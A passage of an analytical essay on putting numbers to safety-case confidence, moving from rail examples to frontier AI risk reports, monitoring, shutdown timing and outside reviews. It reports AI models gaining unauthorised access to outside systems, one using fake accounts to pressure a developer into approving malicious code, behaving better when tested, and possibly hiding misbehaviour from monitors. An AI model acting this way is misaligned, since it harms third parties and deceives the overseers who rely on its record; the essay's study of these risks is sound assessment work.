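Even 26 hours would be little time to spend on an argument of this size. But the estimate covers only choosing the values, and the practitioners' objections were largely about collecting evidence that the values are right.

### Setting a threshold by expected harm

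Graydon and Holloway complain that few of the papers explain how to turn a result into a decision. If a method returns 80 per cent, a reader cannot tell whether that is too little, barely enough or plenty.

One way to set a threshold is to start from the harm that an error would cause. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining the risk if the argument is correct with the risk if it is not, using the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the collider. Setting the overall risk equal to an agreed limit and solving for confidence gives the minimum:

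minimum confidence = (R(not ok) − limit) / (R(not ok) − R(ok))

Suppose the limit for H2 is 1 occurrence per million hours and the argument supports a rate of 0.5. The confidence required then depends on how often H2 could occur if the argument is wrong:

| Rate if the argument is wrong, per million hours | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% |
| 50 | 98.99% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

No single confidence threshold could suit all three designs. Modest confidence is acceptable for a design with a mechanical lock that limits the damage from a mistake, but a design without one requires more confidence than any method described here could support.

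Where there is no fixed limit, a decision maker can weigh the two mistakes against each other. If approving an unsafe train is 99 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, approval makes sense only above 99 per cent confidence. Rejection need not be final, since the company can come back with more evidence. That matters when the calculation gives only a lower limit, because a safe train may fall below the threshold if the argument for it is weak.

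Both calculations treat confidence as a real probability. If one in ten systems rated at 99 per cent confidence misses its targets, requiring 99 per cent confidence does not keep risk to the intended level.

### Setting a threshold by comparison

Nešić and colleagues suggest instead starting from the result for a system already known to be safe and setting the threshold below it. They would also use lower thresholds early in development, to decide whether a safety concept is good enough to start building.

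This approach uses the numbers only to rank systems, so a result of 0.81 could be badly wrong as a probability and still be a useful score if safer systems reliably score higher.

However, the company cannot set the threshold from safe systems alone, because unsafe systems may reach the same scores. It also needs scores for systems that failed, calculated from what people knew before the failure. Suppose its safe systems scored between 0.70 and 0.85 and its failed systems between 0.55 and 0.78. A threshold of 0.70 would accept some of the failed systems, and a threshold of 0.79 would reject some of the safe ones. The company would have to choose which mistake to risk or find a scoring method that separates the two groups better.

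The cases must also be alike in size and layout. In the model of Nešić and colleagues, the fragment with two hazards scores 0.81 and the one with 20 scores 0.56, so only the first would pass a threshold of 0.70, even though the evidence for each hazard is equally good. Rejecting the second may be right if its system is more dangerous, but an author could also get a case to pass by merging hazards on paper.

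### Finding the evidence worth improving

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and measures how much the result changes. For the fragment with two hazards and no evidence for H1, Nešić and colleagues used their network software to colour each node by its influence, and the claim about H1 stood out as influential. This matches the arithmetic, since supplying the missing proof would raise the result from 0.08 to 0.81, while making the hazard review perfect would raise it only to 0.09.

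A less influential input can be the better one to work on if it takes less time to improve. In the complete fragment, suppose ten more weeks of hazard review would raise belief in the review from 0.9 to 0.95, and so raise the total from 0.81 to 0.86. Suppose also that two more weeks of testing would raise belief in the bound on H2 from 0.95 to 0.99. That would raise the total from 0.81 to 0.85, almost the same gain in a fifth of the time.

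The ranking can also reverse when the goal is to reduce harm rather than raise belief. Suppose there is 5 per cent doubt about a hazard that could occur at most twice per million hours, and 1 per cent doubt about another that could occur up to 10,000 times in the same period. Work on the first hazard would raise belief in the top claim more. But the first doubt adds at most 0.1 expected occurrences per million hours, while the second adds up to 100, so a company with time for only one should work on the second.

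Sensitivity analysis can also show whether disputed inputs matter to the decision. Suppose belief in the complete fragment must reach 0.75. If reasonable assessors put belief in one tool's qualification anywhere from 0.95 to 1, belief in the fragment stays between 0.78 and 0.82, so they can leave the disagreement unresolved. If they put belief in the hazard review anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95, belief in the fragment ranges from 0.72 to 0.86, and they need to settle the disagreement before approving anything.

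Changing one input at a time misses errors that affect all of them. If one person supplied every value and was so overconfident that each doubt should be twice as large, correcting them all lowers the total from 0.81 to 0.65, below the threshold of 0.75. Doubling only one doubt would leave the total above the threshold, unless it was the doubt about the hazard review.

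## How have these models been applied to frontier AI systems?

Barrett and colleagues tried Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. They chose an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. Their argument concerned cyber misuse, where criminals or hostile states use a model to attack computer systems. Other safety arguments accept that a model has the ability to cause harm but claim that safeguards contain that ability or that the model is trustworthy.

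### An argument that a model cannot do serious harm

The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It comes from a template by Goemans and colleagues and rests on two claims. The first is that the model would not help anyone carry out conventional attacks, even with its safeguards off. A developer can test this by giving the model hacking tasks. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, and nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet. In the version that Barrett and colleagues developed, the argument for the second claim relies on a quick response:

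- The company will detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days.
- No novel attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so an attack that uses the model will not either.

Barrett and colleagues invented these details as an illustration and do not present the argument as strong. One gap is that the two seven-day periods start at different times. The company's week includes the time before it notices the attack, while the historical record covers damage only from detection onwards. Taking the model offline also doesn't stop attackers from using tools they have already built with it.

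### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities that no test can supply by running a Delphi procedure with a language model in place of the experts. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as futurist or policy analyst. In every round, each copy gave a probability and then received a summary of all the answers. The procedure stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

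The panel was first tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the average Metaculus forecast, and its probabilities were less extreme. But good calibration alone shows little, because if 40 per cent of the questions resolve as "yes", a forecaster who answers "40 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them.

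The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up under investigation:

| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers have datasets that undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
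| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage over human experts, but copies of one model share its training data and mistakes, so their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable without showing that it is accurate. Seven of the eight estimates also lie within 11 points of one another, so the panel does little to show which doubt is most serious.

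If the estimates were taken literally, the argument would fail. The chance that none of the eight defeaters holds is at most 27 per cent, or about 0.03 per cent if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the safety case would remove most of the defeaters.

### Detection, revision and removal

The panel's estimates did not enter the calculation of confidence. For that, Barrett and colleagues assumed values for the step that supports the seven-day limit. It has three claims, each with its own evidence and sideclaim:

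| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision: the company updates the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal: the company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the last column gives 21.8 per cent. The doubts of 52, 19 and 44 per cent add up to more than 100, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. The step also has a sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay. With 80 per cent confidence in that, the product falls to 17.4 per cent.

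Barrett and colleagues then calculated that 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day limit would require each of the seven inputs to be about 99.3 per cent, whichever of the two rules the assessor uses. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future conduct, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. This step is also only a small part of a full safety case.

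In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example and concluded that the product of the three figures is exact here, because each claim assumes the one before it and the figures form a conditional chain.

That holds only if the 81 per cent is the chance of a timely revision *given that* monitoring detects every attack within a day. If the three figures are separate estimates, the chance that all three claims are true could be anything from 0 to 48 per cent. Barrett and colleagues treated the claims as independent in their calculation, but admitted that the same budget and staff might affect all three.

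Even if the 21.8 per cent figure is exact, it is the chance that the company meets all three deadlines, which is a stricter condition than finishing within seven days. A company that takes two days to detect an attack, three to revise the safety case and one to remove the model misses the first deadline but still finishes in six days. Confidence that the company will meet the seven-day limit should therefore be higher than 21.8 per cent, by an amount that depends on how long each stage usually takes.

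Barrett and colleagues also used the calculation to decide which doubt, or defeater, to investigate first. One is that past attacks without AI went undetected for many weeks, and another is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. On their assumed figures, refuting the first would raise confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, and refuting the second to 20 per cent. They gave the first priority because of this larger gain, and because they judged it more likely to hold and easier to investigate.

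Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to obtain, but that trying to obtain them improves a safety case. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. The two defeaters are useful discoveries, but a reviewer could have found both by reading the argument critically, without calculating anything. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, because those who write a safety case have a motive to find it convincing.

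### Why the inputs are harder to justify than in engineering

Frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, and few agreed limits on how often a hazard may occur. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining an unacceptable risk as a probability above X per cent of losing more than $Y billion or more than Z lives in a million. This has the form of a hazard bound, but someone still has to choose X, Y and Z.

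AI models also change much faster than train doors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report covers the models the company had on 15 July, and Anthropic released another, Opus 5, after that date. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. Evidence from one version therefore supports claims about the next only with a sideclaim that the two are similar in the ways that matter.

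A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

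The answer makes a large difference to what a clean record is worth. Suppose an assessor divides their belief about a new model as follows:

- 90 per cent that it is safe
- 5 per cent that it misbehaves in one run out of 100, in tests and in real use alike
- 5 per cent that it misbehaves equally often in real use but never in a test

A thousand clean test runs practically rule out the second possibility but provide no evidence against the third. Confidence that the model is safe rises to 0.9/0.95, or 94.7 per cent, and no further tests of this kind can raise it. Salako and Zhao's assessors reached a similar limit when they suspected the test equipment could not detect failures. To raise confidence further, a developer needs tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

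Attackers cause a different problem because they look for the inputs that make a system fail. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will send one about once per million attempts, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time and share it. Attackers also try to avoid detection, so a monitoring system that caught 90 per cent of last year's attacks may catch fewer once they learn how it works.

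### Counting rare behaviour

AI companies have one advantage over aircraft makers in that they can run a model millions of times and keep a transcript of everything it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what these transcripts can and cannot establish. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

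Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth turned up in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

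AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its separate exercise with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

The table converts these counts into rates. If the runs were independent and the searches missed nothing, an assessor with a flat prior could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than the figure in the last column.

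| Runs counted | Incidents | Observed rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts | 4 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 53 million |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 141,000 from the first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 43 AISI runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3 |

Statistical uncertainty changes each rate by a factor of less than three, while the choice of which runs to include changes it by a factor of millions. A hazard bound for this behaviour should be based only on runs in which the model could reach outside systems, and most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of that. The AISI runs come closest to meeting this condition, but they cover only one model, without its usual cyber safeguards, on one kind of task. Their rate also includes a broader class of incident than the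 other rows.

The searches may also have missed some incidents. The wide search found all four that Anthropic already knew about, but a search that misses 40 per cent of incidents would still find all four 13 per cent of the time.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. To use their rate to bound catastrophic harm, an assessor would also need the probability that such an incident becomes a catastrophe, which no record of past cases provides.

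A physical or technical barrier can limit harm whatever the model does, as a mechanical lock does for a train door. For example, AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. But Anthropic's four incidents happened because such a barrier was not working, so an assessor also needs evidence that the barrier works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar lapse, which lasted eleven months. An assessor who assumed that the filters covered every conversation would have miscalculated the risk for those 133 million chats.

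### Risk ratings in words

Anthropic rates its overall risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. These ratings show that the estimated risk rose, but not by how much.

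The argument behind the August rating is structured like a probability calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, explains that the report divides the expected harm into three terms, for known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Each term is the product of three factors, roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely that harm is to escape mitigation. For known misalignment, the likelihood is "high" because Anthropic has already seen examples, and the other two factors are "low".

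Verbal probabilities such as "low" can be multiplied only if they stand for numbers. If "low" can mean anything from 1 to 20 per cent, the product of two "low" probabilities can be anything from 0.01 to 4 per cent, a 400-fold range.

The same vagueness can hide a mistake in the reasoning. One part of the argument claims that Anthropic is likely to prevent harm from misaligned models inside the company, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out its four steps:

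1. A model that tries to cause harm will probably try several times.
2. Some of those attempts will probably happen where Anthropic monitors the model.
3. Anthropic will probably detect at least one of them.
4. Having detected one, it will probably be able to prevent the harm.

This is a conditional chain, like detection, revision and removal. If each step has a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before, all four succeed with a probability of only 41 per cent, so the conclusion is more likely to be false than true even though each step is likely. For the conclusion to reach 80 per cent, each step would need a probability of about 95 per cent. Anthropic may well believe that its steps are that strong, but a reader cannot infer this from the word "likely".

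Dependence is a problem elsewhere in the argument. Anthropic cites four lines of evidence against unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. It says two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This combined rating is justified only to the extent that the four lines can fail independently. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, much of the argument treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety. This inference depends on a single earlier claim, that models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour. If they can hide it, Anthropic would expect to observe none whether or not its models were safe.

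Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that models can hide what they are doing and, if they can, a 20 per cent chance that one of them is severely misaligned. The overall probability of severe misalignment is then at least 2 per cent, no matter how strong the evidence would be if models could not hide anything. An assessor who treated the four lines of evidence as independent could get a much smaller figure.

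None of the report's eight main claims about misalignment includes a hazard bound or a numerical credence. Anthropic could supply both without being more certain than it is now. For example, it could publish a range of probabilities for each factor, so readers could see which factor accounts for most of the risk.

### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and say it was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

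Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

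A reviewer can thus agree with a conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it. The reviewer's reasons matter for the next model, because limited capabilities stop being a reason for confidence as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied on what Anthropic had written, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a second, independent assessment would be.

The report's section on automated research is easier to check. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the rate before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold, but said it was "less confident" in that assessment than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models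 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticised the equivalent section of the February report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". In August, the threshold was a number, so the two sides could disagree about something definite. But the threshold is a limit on the pace of research, and exceeding it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

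OpenAI has adopted safety cases too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes them as evidence-based safety arguments and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI also says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Engineers can test this figure by issuing halt orders, and it is far shorter than the one day that Barrett and colleagues allowed for removal. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and one of the doubts in Barrett and colleagues' example was whether managers under pressure would give it. The figure limits only the response time, so an assessor would still need to estimate how often a model causes harm before anyone decides to stop it.
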